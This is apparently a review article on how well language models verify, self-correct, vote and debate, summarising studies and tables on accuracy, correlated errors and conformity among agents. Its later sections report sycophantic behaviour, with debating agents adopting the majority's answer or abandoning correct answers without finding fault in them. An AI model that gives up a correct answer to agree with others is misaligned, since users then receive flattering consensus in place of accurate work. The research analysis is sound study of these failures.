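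In "The Generative AI Paradox", GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or both outperformed people at writing answers on 10 of 13 language datasets but did worse than people at choosing the correct one. Because this compares models with people, it doesn't show that the models judged worse than they wrote. In the image experiments, models scored higher at choosing a picture than at producing one. People who can write an expert answer can usually also tell a good answer from a bad one, but the language results undermine the same inference about models.

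A verifier also loses its advantage if it has to write its own answer key. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) distinguishes judging a given item from listing every acceptable item. Writing that list means generating answers from scratch, and a verifier that leaves out a valid answer will later reject it.

Verification also becomes harder when the verifier has to locate the flaw. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, collected 2,186 worked solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. In one, the model correctly placed "hypochlorite" second in a list of four words, then dropped it two steps later. Human annotators agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested, correctly identified that step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, only 53%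 of the time. Yet a model that was told where the mistake was could often produce a correct solution from that point.

Here models repaired mistakes more easily than they located them. This is consistent with flaws being easy to recognise, because locating a mistake in a 12-step solution means choosing among 13 answers, counting "no mistake", rather than between two. Models that were given the location also didn't have to work out whether the solution contained a mistake. When models reasoned about each step separately, they became much more likely to find mistakes in solutions that had none, as the 2% example suggests.

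Newer models are better at locating mistakes, but they are still worse at this than at judging whether a step or a whole solution is correct. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash Preview correctly labelled 81.6% of the steps taken by agents using tools, but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. On the olympiad solutions of Pandit and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 89.7% at judging whole solutions and 70.6% at finding the first error. Both scores average its success on correct and faulty solutions, so accepting every solution would score 50%. When the models had to give a verdict on every step, GPT-5's first-error score rose to 76.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5% to 66.1%.

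Many of the 29 verifiers in that study were far weaker. GPT-4.1 scored 56% on individual steps because it accepted almost everything. Verifiers that were better at solving such problems generally ranked higher, which suggests that a model needs some skill at a task before it can judge attempts at it. Pandit and colleagues nevertheless conclude that verification tends to be easier than solving, since GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 usually judged a larger share of their own steps correctly than they had got right. A model that accepts all of its own steps judges exactly as many correctly as it got right, so only the excess is evidence of skill. But where most steps are wrong, a model could also produce an excess by rejecting everything.

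### Can a single model correct itself?

If judging is easier than answering, a model should be able to improve an answer by reviewing it. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested this without outside feedback. The model answered a question, looked for problems in its answer, and answered again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. Three wordings of the review request didn't prevent the losses.

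Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revision as soon as the answer was right. Under that rule, GPT-4 improved from 95.5% to 97.5%, because the model revised only its wrong answers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the models could not reliably judge their own reasoning. This is plausible, although repeated guessing would also raise scores on multiple-choice questions under this rule.

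Results are better for newer models, at least on some tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on several benchmarks in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* In SAT problems, the model has to assign true or false to variables so that a logical formula holds. A solution can be very hard to find, but checking one only means substituting the values. The multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of expert questions whose answers are much harder to check. The "lost" columns give the share of initially right answers that became wrong, calculated from the counts Stav and colleagues report.

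| Model | SAT, first answer | SAT, revised | Lost | HLE, first answer | HLE, revised | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% | 65.0% | 6% | 9.5% | 12.5% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% | 93.6% | 0% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% | 92.7% | 1% | 13.5% | 20.0% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% | 82.9% | 1% | 16.5% | 23.5% | 52% |
| Gemini Pro (3 Preview for SAT, 2.5 for HLE) | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% | 35.4% | 27% |

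Accuracy rose in every case, but for different reasons. On SAT, the models kept nearly all of their right answers and corrected many wrong ones, as we would expect if they can check their answers. On HLE, four of the five models abandoned more than half of their right answers but changed an even larger number of wrong answers to right ones. Their first answers were so often wrong that many of the right ones may have been lucky, in which case the revisions look more like new guesses than corrections.

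The HLE and SAT results in the table are not strictly comparable, because Stav and colleagues had the models write an explicit critique before revising on HLE but revise directly on SAT. The critique may therefore account for some of the losses. They also didn't compare revision with a second independent attempt. On another benchmark, BBEH, they used the same procedure throughout, and self-correction helped more on tasks whose answers GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 rated as easier to check (rank correlation 0.65). It also helped more on tasks that needed more reasoning (correlation 0.54).

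More reviewing can make results worse. In Codenames, a word game with no single right move, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small models, including those trained to reason at length, self-correction beyond a certain length is associated with lower accuracy.

### Which properties of a task decide the direction?

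The most important condition is that the answer itself contains what the verifier needs to check it. This is true of a number's factors or a SAT assignment but not of the name of a capital city, and a summary can be checked only if the verifier also has the article. The verifier must also be able to carry out the check, which the smaller models couldn't do even for sudoku. It also matters how wrong answers differ from right ones, since an irrelevant summary is easy to reject but one with a single altered detail is not. The verifier's advantage shrinks or reverses when the generator can choose among many acceptable answers, or when the verifier has to locate the flaw or write an answer key.

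Parmar and colleagues explained their data-cleaning results by whether the critic could check each item against the table. There may be two further reasons why their critic did worse on the generation tasks. Filling in a missing value is similar to answering a trivia question, so the critic often needs the same knowledge as the generator. Many different workflows may also serve the same purpose, so a critic that judges a workflow against only one of them can mistake a sound alternative for an error.

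## What do voting and debate do to the answers agents generate?

When agents vote, the answer each is most likely to give becomes even more likely to win, whether it is right or wrong. Suppose five agents independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 60% chance of being right. The majority will be right 68% of the time, and with 25 agents this rises to 85%. But if each agent has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right 32% of the time with five agents and 15% with 25.

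Voting can help on some questions and hurt on others, so a model's average score doesn't show whether voting will help it overall. A model might average 60% on a test because it has a 90% chance of answering correctly on the easy half and a 30% chance on the hard half. A majority vote among five copies of the model raises accuracy on the easy half to 99% but lowers it on the hard half to 16%, so the average falls to 58%.

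Voting works better on questions with many possible answers, because wrong answers can split the vote. Suppose each of the five agents has a 40% chance of being right, but no two wrong agents ever give the same answer. The right answer then wins whenever at least two agents give it, which happens 66% of the time. If the wrong agents all agreed, it would win about half as often.

Choi and colleagues proved a general version of this. Let K be the number of possible answers, N the number of agents, and Δ the lead of the right answer over the most popular wrong one, measured as a difference in probability. If N is greater than K/Δ², the vote succeeds with a probability of at least

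1 − exp(−N(Δ/√K − 1/√N)²)

If agents choose the right answer more often than any other, the probability that a plurality vote selects it approaches 1 as the group grows, even if it gets far less than half of the votes. But the guarantee is weak for groups of a practical size. With four options and a 10-point lead, it applies only to groups of more than 400 agents. A simpler bound covers agents that are right more than half of the time. For five agents that are each right 60% of the time, it guarantees a success rate of at least 9.5%, while the true rate is 68%.

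### How much do the agents' errors overlap?

These calculations assume that agents err independently. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Hear Both Sides*, show how quickly the benefit shrinks when they don't. They treat each agent's answer as an estimate that scatters around the truth, with a correlation of ρ between any two agents. Averaging N such answers reduces the scatter only as much as a smaller number of independent answers would:

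effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and adding more agents can never raise that above two. These figures are optimistic because the formula assumes that each agent is right on average, and averaging the agents' answers doesn't remove a bias they all share.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, with a mean of 0.77. At that mean, the formula makes the three models equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for people, and at 0.2 three people would be equivalent to 2.1. Some shared error is unavoidable, because when an unlikely event happens, everyone is wrong in the same direction. The human figures include this effect too, but they come from other research,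 so the size of the difference between models and people is uncertain.

On multiple-choice questions, overlap shows up as agreement on the same wrong option. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both answered a question wrongly. Among 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, where each question has three wrong options, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same architecture. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after controlling for those factors, so a team of the best models from several companies may be less varied than it looks.

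Random choice is a weak baseline for agreement on errors, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the trend. When the key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer are counted as agreeing on an error. Such questions make up a larger share of a good model's errors because it makes few others.

The overlap in mistakes varies widely between pairs of models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) had models answer GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, five times each. Among pairs of answers in which at least one was wrong, it measured how often both models had made the same mistake. In the four pairs of models it used as illustrations, the share ranged from 2% to 47%.

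When models often make the same mistakes, a vote among them can score lower than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best of them scored 90.5% alone. The paper attributes this to correlated errors, but a vote that counts every model equally also suffers if many of the models are weak. Using the best model instead requires knowing in advance which one it is.

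At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, which the paper cites as evidence that the group has the knowledge but can't extract it by voting. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the questions had four options, at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time.

### Does discussion add anything to a vote?

In 2023, Du and colleagues reported that debate among GPT-3.5 agents did better than a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and biographies. Either the extra answers or the discussion could produce such a gain. Choi and colleagues separated the two by comparing the agents' vote before any discussion with their vote after it. Five agents took seven tests covering arithmetic, school mathematics (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, common sense, sentence completion and judging which of two replies is more helpful or less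 harmful. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Single agent | Vote, no discussion | Debate, 2 rounds | Debate, 3 rounds | Debate, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 71.1% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.9% | 67.6% |

Voting alone did better than debate for both models, although it needed only five answers per question and a two-round debate needed those five plus ten revisions. Longer debates scored lower still. With Qwen, a version of debate in which one central agent combined the others' answers and wrote the update averaged 65.5% after two rounds, which was worse than a single agent.

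For Qwen, the whole gap between voting and a two-round debate comes from the arithmetic test. On 100 sums, a single agent scored 81% and voting scored 99%, while debate scored 76% after two rounds and 67% after three. On the other six tests, voting averaged 73.2% and the two-round debate 73.4%, compared with 70.5% for a single agent. For Llama, voting still led debate by 2.5 points without the arithmetic test, and about half of that lead came from GSM8K.

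Choi and colleagues also tried a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, on two of the tests. On GSM8K, it scored 75.7% alone, 94.3% with a vote and 94.0% with a two-round debate. When they gave the agents different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, debate did slightly better than voting on the medical questions (84.2% against 82.4%) but much worse on GSM8K.

### The martingale argument

To explain these results, Choi and colleagues describe agents that count one another's answers and ignore the reasoning. Each agent has a positive weight for every possible answer, and its chance of giving an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. (Formally, the agent draws a set of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with these weights, and then draws its answer from those probabilities.) In each round, it reads everyone's answers, including its own, and adds one to the weight of an answer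 for each agent that gave it:

new weights = old weights + counts

Suppose five identical agents start with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. On average, three of them will give the right answer. The weights then become 9 and 6, and the chance of being right is still 60%. If four agents happen to be right, the chance rises to 10/15, or 67%. If only two are right, it falls to 8/15, or 53%. These rises and falls balance out. Let p be the agent's chance of being right before the round, S its total weight and n the number of answers it reads. Its expected chance after the round is

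(Sp + np) / (S + n) = p

Mathematicians call a quantity a martingale if its expected next value equals its present value. In Pólya's urn, a classic example, someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The proportion of each colour drifts, but its expected value stays the same.

The term np depends on the assumption that the agents whose answers an agent reads are right as often, on average, as the agent itself, which holds if the agents are identical and all read one another. The other important assumption is that a right answer sways an agent no more than a wrong one does. If sound arguments persuaded agents more often than faulty ones, p would tend to rise. The theorem therefore shows what happens if agents only count how many others gave each answer, not that discussion is useless. Experiments have to establish whether real agents do more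 than that. Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed almost flat from round to round, as the model predicts.

The vote can get worse even when the agents' average accuracy stays the same. Suppose five agents, each with a 60% chance of being right, all adopt the answer of one of them chosen at random. Each still has a 60% chance, but they now all give the same answer, so the vote is right 60% of the time instead of 68%. Discussion that makes agents more alike removes the independence that gave the vote its advantage. On Qwen's arithmetic test, this loss of independence could explain a fall from 99% to about 81%, the score of a single agent. The further fall to 67% suggests that agents also abandoned right answers.

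Results from two changes to the procedure support this reading. When agents that already agreed with the majority had to keep their answers, Qwen's average after two rounds of debate rose from 73% to about 76%, just below the result of voting without discussion. When agents had to keep any correct answer, the average after five rounds was 82.9%. This second rule requires the answer key and rewards repeated guessing, as in the self-correction studies that stopped revising once an answer was right.

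### Debate against the same number of attempts

A fair test should give voting as many answers as debate. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) did this in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* with 23 open models of 0.6 to 109 billion parameters. In the debate, three agents answered independently and then revised twice, producing nine answers per question. The control was a vote among nine independent answers from the same model. The table shows the average scores across the models.

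| Test | One attempt | Debate | Vote among nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Difficult science (GPQA Diamond) | 49.1% | 54.3% | 54.9% |

Debate beat a single attempt wherever there was room for improvement, but it never clearly beat voting. On the common-sense questions, voting won by a statistically significant 2.3 points. Debate also took 1.6 times as long and used 3.4 times as many tokens, mostly because agents had to read one another's answers.

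Discussion changed about 7.6% of the agents' answers from wrong to right and 4.0% from right to wrong. This conflicts with a strict martingale, in which the two would balance, but it doesn't show that agents recognised the better argument. If an agent that disagrees with the other two simply adopts their answer, its own answer will usually become right, because the majority is right on most questions, and the result of the vote will stay the same.

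Debates also reversed some wrong majorities, which copying the majority can't explain. Teams of identical models reversed 42.9% of the wrong majorities from the first round, and mixed teams reversed 63.7%. Measuring the net benefit would also require the number of correct majorities they reversed. Extra votes can also reverse a wrong majority, since a wrong answer that leads among three votes may lose after six more are added.

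Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange. Ten mixed teams averaged 84.6% before discussion, 87.2% after one exchange, and between 87.0% and 87.5% after two to four exchanges.

Greater variety among the agents didn't give debate an advantage either. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models, which averaged 88.4% with debate and 89.4% with a vote among nine independent answers from the same models. Voting had its largest advantage in the weaker teams. In teams of three strong models, debate won by a statistically significant 0.4 points, so voting's overall advantage may not carry over to much stronger models. Assigning personas, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles, lowered accuracy, and three nearly identical personas lowered it more than three very different ones.

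Details of the set-up can easily create a difference between voting and debate. Debate transcripts grow with each round, and in five of the models they filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The agents then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed voting by 1.8 points, but the gap fell to less than 0.1 points after Ferreira and colleagues enlarged the windows. On GPQA Diamond, a set-up error favoured debate instead. Some models had too few tokens to finish their reasoning, which hurt the independent attempts more, and debate's 3.2-point lead disappeared once the models had enough.

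The token limit may also have affected the results in *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi, 2026), which allowed each method at most 960 generated tokens per question. That left 320 for each of three votes and 192 for each agent's opening answer in a debate. No method won consistently. On questions that require combining several facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.7% with one answer, 40.3% with a vote and 43.7% with debate. On GSM8K, it scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with a vote. Ministral 3 8B did best on GSM8K with a single answer, scoring 90.7%, compared with 74.7% for the vote. Hu and colleagues suspect that the higher temperature of the voting attempts hurt the arithmetic. Some of those attempts contained no answer, so the shorter limit may also have contributed.

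Their results also show that debate helped, and did little harm, when the agents' votes produced no majority. On the multi-fact questions, Llama's three votes all differed in 74 cases, and debate corrected 16 wrong results and spoiled only 2 right ones. In the 127 cases where all three votes agreed, it corrected 17 and spoiled 18.

The best evidence for debate comes from methods that control what agents read. In *Hear Both Sides*, an additional agent selected the messages that disagreed most with one another and with the majority, and passed only those on. Agents also saw the previous vote and a measure of each answer's uncertainty. Across four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the method's average score was 1.1 to 5.9 points higher than that of a vote without discussion. Ordinary debate scored 0.3 and 2.9 points higher than the vote for two of the models, and 1.1 and 7.1 points lower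 for the other two. But the vote used only the first round of answers, so extra computation may account for some of the method's improvement.

### Voting or agreement after a discussion

Kaesberg and colleagues compared ways for a group of agents to settle on one answer after discussing a question. They tested four voting rules and three levels of required agreement, using three Llama 3 8B agents with different expert personas. They conclude that voting suits reasoning questions and requiring agreement suits knowledge questions.

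Voting's advantage over agreement on reasoning tests was uneven. Voting averaged 54.8% on murder mysteries, compared with 28.4% for agreement, and had an F1 of 56.7% against 43.6% on reading comprehension. On StrategyQA, which requires several steps of reasoning, the two were practically equal, at 58.6% and 58.4%. On the three knowledge tests, agreement led by only 1.3 to 4.9 points, and scores often varied by 2 or 3 points between runs.

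The comparison also varied the amount of discussion. Agents couldn't vote until after their third turn, so voting groups averaged 3.4 rounds, while groups that required agreement averaged 1.4. Some of the difference may come from the extra discussion rather than from the rule. In a separate test on StrategyQA, accuracy tended to fall slightly with more rounds before the vote and to rise slightly with more agents.

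Requiring agreement worked better on reading questions whose answer wasn't in the text, and the stricter the requirement, the better it worked. This makes sense if agents can easily block an invented answer by refusing to accept it. But under approval voting, where agents could support as many answers as they liked, they often supported all of them, and 59% of discussions ended without a decision.

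Kaesberg and colleagues also tested two ways of keeping agents' ideas separate for longer. Accuracy improved by up to 3.3% when every agent wrote its own draft before reading the others', and by up to 7.4% when agents communicated less while refining their answers. These results support keeping answers independent, as does the arithmetic of voting.

### What replaces a vote when no two answers match?

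Two essays on the same subject never match word for word, and neither do most plans, so a system can't vote on them by counting identical answers. Programs that behave identically can also differ in their text, but a system can run them on the same inputs and vote on the outputs. For prose, Choi and colleagues suggest grouping answers by similarity of meaning and counting the groups. Alternatively, a model can read all the drafts and choose the best one or the one most consistent with the others, or it can write a new text that combines them. If the model chooses a draft, the result can't be better than the best draft. Writing a new text can combine the strengths of several drafts, but also their errors.

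In an early test, *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) had six models draft answers to general instructions, then had one of the six either synthesise a final answer from all the drafts or select one draft. The synthesised answers won significantly more often on AlpacaEval 2.0, in which a model compares two answers and picks the better one. Scores also rose with the number of drafts, and were higher when the drafts came from several models than when one model wrote them all.

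*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) found that combining several drafts from the single best model often gave better results than combining drafts from different models. The quality and variety of the drafts each improved results when the other was held constant. But adding different models usually means adding weaker ones, and the loss of quality can outweigh the gain in variety. Ferreira and colleagues similarly found that a team's accuracy on questions with right answers depended mainly on how good its members were.

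Creative writing is the clearest case of discussion improving generated text. In *Creative Generation via Multi-Agent Debate*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had five agents write drafts, read one another's work and revise twice, after which the same model chose the best text. For comparison, it also chose the best of five drafts written without discussion. A much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored the chosen texts' quality out of 100. The researchers repeated each task 15 times and estimated how many distinct texts this produced, from 1 (all the same) to 15 (all different). The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

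| Task | Quality: one draft | Best of five | Debate | Variety: one draft | Best of five | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific ideas | 66.5 | 67.2 | 74.0 | 2.54 | 2.58 | 2.47 |
| Argumentative essays | 73.7 | 74.2 | 80.6 | 1.52 | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| Inventive problem-solving | 64.2 | 66.9 | 76.3 | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.48 |
| General creative writing | 74.9 | 76.5 | 80.2 | 2.24 | 2.21 | 2.21 |

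Choosing among drafts barely improved quality, but debate raised it by 5 to 12 points over a single draft. Gemma 3 12B showed the same pattern with smaller gains. In arithmetic, an agent that adopts another's idea may replace a right answer with a wrong one, whereas an agent writing an essay can often add another's point and keep its own. However, debate used more computation, because it produced 15 texts per task while the choice was among only five. A model also assigned all the scores, and it may give higher scores to the fuller or more polished texts that revision tends to produce.

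The paper stresses the loss of variety, but the loss was only 1% to 9% across the two models. A single agent already produced only 1.5 to 2.7 different texts in 15 attempts, so most of the sameness was there before any discussion. The paper also argues that if agents become more alike within a discussion, the results of separate discussions must become more alike too, but this is true only if each discussion pulls its agents towards the same typical answer. If the agents in each discussion all copied one draft chosen at random, they would agree completely, yet the final texts from separate discussions would vary as much as single drafts.

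The researchers increased variety by giving each agent a different way of thinking, such as emotional or analogical, and showing it only the two drafts least like its own. For Qwen3-8B, this raised the number of different scientific ideas from 2.47 to 3.04, but quality fell from 74.0 to 71.5. On the other three tasks, variety also rose, and quality was about the same as with ordinary debate or slightly higher.

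On questions of opinion, discussion may change very little. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three recent models, including versions of GPT-5.6, discuss 50 survey questions on politics and society. Instructions to be friendly or hostile strongly affected how much the models claimed to agree, but in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first. Qian didn't measure the quality of the answers, but a discussion that changes so few choices will rarely change the result of a vote.

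Factual writing shows less sign of improvement. Choi and colleagues had Qwen2.5-7B summarise 30 news articles and measured how many words the summaries shared with human ones. The scores hardly changed over three rounds of debate. Ferreira and colleagues had models write biographies of 40 computer scientists and checked each claim against a reference article. Of the claims the article could settle, 54.6% were correct when one agent wrote alone and 55.6% after a debate.

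They also pooled the claims from nine independent biographies, found that 64.6% of the claims were correct, and concluded that reading other agents' drafts makes a biography less accurate. But the single biographies were also independent, and they scored 10 points lower than the pool. Ferreira and colleagues attribute 2 of those points to temperature and the other 8 to the number of drafts, partly because some models' single biographies were unrepresentative. If pooling can raise the score that much without changing how the agents write, the 9-point gap between the pool and debate is weak evidence that discussion did harm. A system would also still have to decide which of the pooled claims to keep in a finished biography.

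## How does revision after criticism turn right answers wrong?

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) describes a debate in which GPT-4o-mini replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The question was how much more likely Jerry is to roll a number above 3 with a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The chances are 50% and 25%, so the answer is 25 percentage points. GPT-4o-mini first answered correctly. The program then showed it the solutions of two other agents, running Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and asked for an updated answer. This time GPT-4o-mini treated the first even number as used up, which left two even numbers out of six for the second roll. That lowered the chance of two even numbers to 16.67% and raised the answer to 33.33 percentage points.

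Here the agent lost the right answer while rewriting its solution. An agent can also lose it while revising by copying another agent's answer. Even if the agent keeps 25, the program may not find that number if the reply is cut off. And 25 will lose the vote if the other two agents both answer 33.33.

### Ten copies of one model

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, tried to separate the effect of reading other agents' answers from the effect of revising. Ten copies of a model answered each question, and each copy then revised its answer twice. In the debate, every agent saw the other nine answers, each with a stated confidence and up to 140 tokens of reasoning. In one control the agents revised in isolation, and in the other they read reasoning about unrelated questions. Every condition ended in a vote, so even the isolated control combined ten revised answers, which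 makes it a stronger system than the single agents that became less accurate when they reviewed their own work in the study by Huang and colleagues.

GSM-Hard contains school mathematics problems with unusually large numbers. MMLU-Hard is a selection of MMLU questions on physics, mathematics, logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen answered 1,017 of the GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and dataset used 100 questions. The table gives averages over three runs.

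| Test and model | One answer | Vote after debate | Vote after isolated revision | Vote after unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
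| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

Debate scored lower than isolated revision in all six rows, and lower than revision after unrelated reasoning in five. It also used more than twice as many tokens as isolated revision. The gap between debate and the higher-scoring control was statistically significant on both tests for Qwen and Ministral, but on neither for Llama.

Most of Qwen's large gain on GSM-Hard came from the act of revising. The first prompt asked for no more than four lines of reasoning, and a single agent allowed to reason at greater length and told to check its work scored 43.5%.

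The evidence for Qwen's 6-point deficit on MMLU-Hard is weaker than its p-value (below 0.001) suggests. The test counted 300 results, but they came from the same 100 questions answered three times, and debate scored 63%, 65% and 54% in the three runs. Those runs used a temperature of 0.4. When Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the experiment at 0.7, debate scored 61.7% and isolated revision 60.0%. On GSM-Hard, isolated revision still led by 1.4 points at the higher temperature.

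Bertalanič and Fortuna describe three ways debate can fail: agents adopt the majority's answer, agents abandon sound reasoning, or a right answer that some of them still hold is outvoted. All three occur, but the main figure reported for each is a poor measure of the harm.

### Adopting the majority's answer

The paper reports that up to 85.5% of agents (Qwen on MMLU-Hard) adopted the most common answer from the previous round, and it calls this sycophancy, meaning agreement with others at the expense of the truth. But for its additional experiments, the paper defines the rate as the share of all agents whose answer matches the most common one, whether or not they changed it. The main figures appear to use the same count. In the control with unrelated reasoning, 25.4% of Qwen's answers matched the most common answer to some other question, which is about what chance would give with four options.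 Before any discussion, 87.2% of Qwen's agents already agreed with the most common answer in their team, so the 85.5% match rate afterwards doesn't measure how many gave in.

Agents agree more after reading each other's answers than after revising in isolation. On GSM-Hard, agreement among Qwen's agents rose from 58.4% before discussion to 83.5% after debate, but only to 73.0% after isolated revision. For Llama, agreement was 67.6% after debate and 46.5% after isolated revision. When each Qwen agent saw only two other agents' answers, agreement still reached 78.4%.

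Conformity can also help, because a wrong agent may copy a right one. From one round to the next, Qwen's agents on GSM-Hard abandoned 6.9% of their right answers but corrected 18.8% of their wrong ones. But agents have little basis for choosing which answer to copy. In the first round, 81.8% of Qwen's confidence scores were exactly 100. Right agents reported an average of 99.1 and wrong agents 97.6. The prompt also put an agent's own right answer at a disadvantage, because it included that answer without the reasoning behind it, while each of the nine other answers came with an argument.

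In one transcript from Wynn and colleagues, an agent abandons a correct answer without finding any fault in it. The question was what else a concert hall can be used for, and GPT-4o-mini had correctly chosen "theater". After another exchange with two Llama agents, it still called theater "a strong candidate" but switched to "university building" because another agent had stressed how many uses a concert hall has. The generator in the data-cleaning study similarly accepted 95.3% of its critic's points.

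Wynn and colleagues tested ten teams of three agents, using different combinations of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They compared each team's vote before and after discussion on 100 questions per test, and repeated this five times. On common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA), all ten teams got worse, by 0.8 to 8.0 points. Seven got worse on MMLU, and four on school mathematics (GSM8K). The largest loss was on MMLU, where the accuracy of a team with one Llama agent and two Mistral agents fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. The accuracy of the team with three GPT-4o-mini agents changed by less than a point on every test.

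In these debates, agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, whereas Ferreira and colleagues found nearly twice as many corrections as harmful changes. The weaker models may account for part of the difference. Three Mistral agents scored 24.4% on MMLU after debate, no better than guessing among four options. Wynn and colleagues suspect that training on human approval makes models too agreeable, but they didn't test this. They also had no group of agents that revised alone, so some of the losses may come from rewriting rather than from the influence of other agents.

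Mixed teams do not always do worse after debate than after isolated revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna's team of five Llama agents and five Ministral agents scored 62.0% on GSM-Hard after debate and 50.0% after isolated revision, although this was a single run of 100 problems.

### Abandoning sound reasoning

Ministral on GSM-Hard had the worst result in the study. Its agents abandoned 70.0% of their right answers from one round to the next and corrected only 10.7% of their wrong ones. Agreement was 42.3% after debate, compared with 55.2% in isolation, so the agents weren't converging on a shared mistake. In a third of all cases, isolated revision reached the right answer and debate did not. In 96% of those cases, at least one debating agent had started with the right answer, and in 56%, most of the team had.

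Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute this to models performing worse when the prompt is long. The control with unrelated reasoning supports their explanation, since it also scored much lower than isolated revision (31.3% against 48.3%).

However, a limit on reply length probably exaggerated the damage. Bertalanič and Fortuna found this problem on MMLU-Hard, where they had first allowed 350 tokens per reply. Ministral wrote longer replies after reading those of other agents, and by the last round of debate 82.2% of its replies ran out of space before stating a final answer. Debate scored 40.7% and isolated revision 67.0%. With 1,024 tokens, the scores were 62.0% and 65.3%, so the limit had caused 23 points of the original 26.3-point gap.

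They kept the 350-token limit for GSM-Hard because the program could extract an answer from more than 99% of replies there. But the paper's token counts suggest that Ministral's replies in the last round of debate averaged about 338 tokens, so most must have come close to the limit. A program can find a number in an unfinished calculation, and that number will usually be wrong. If this happened often, the 70% partly reflects calculations that the limit cut off. Repeating the GSM-Hard experiment with a higher limit would show whether it does.

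Larger models and models trained to reason at length seem to keep more of their right answers. Qwen2.5-32B lost none of its right answers in the last round on GSM-Hard, although debate still scored lower than isolated revision (58.6% against 63.0%). Qwen3-8B, in its reasoning mode, changed only 2% to 6% of its answers per round. On MMLU-Hard, it scored 86% with a vote without discussion, 87% after isolated revision and 90% after debate. On GSM-Hard, debate made almost no difference. Both tests of the reasoning model used only 100 questions.

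### Outvoting a right answer

After debate, at least one Ministral agent had the right answer on 53.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, but the team's vote was right on only 20.7%. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat gaps like this 32.3-point one as a measure of how often a team discards a right answer because its agents conform.

The gap is often larger without debate, so it doesn't measure harm from debate. For Qwen on MMLU-Hard, it was 13.7 points after debate and 21.0 after isolated revision, even though isolated revision scored higher. Isolated agents give more varied answers, so one of them is more likely to be right, if only by luck.

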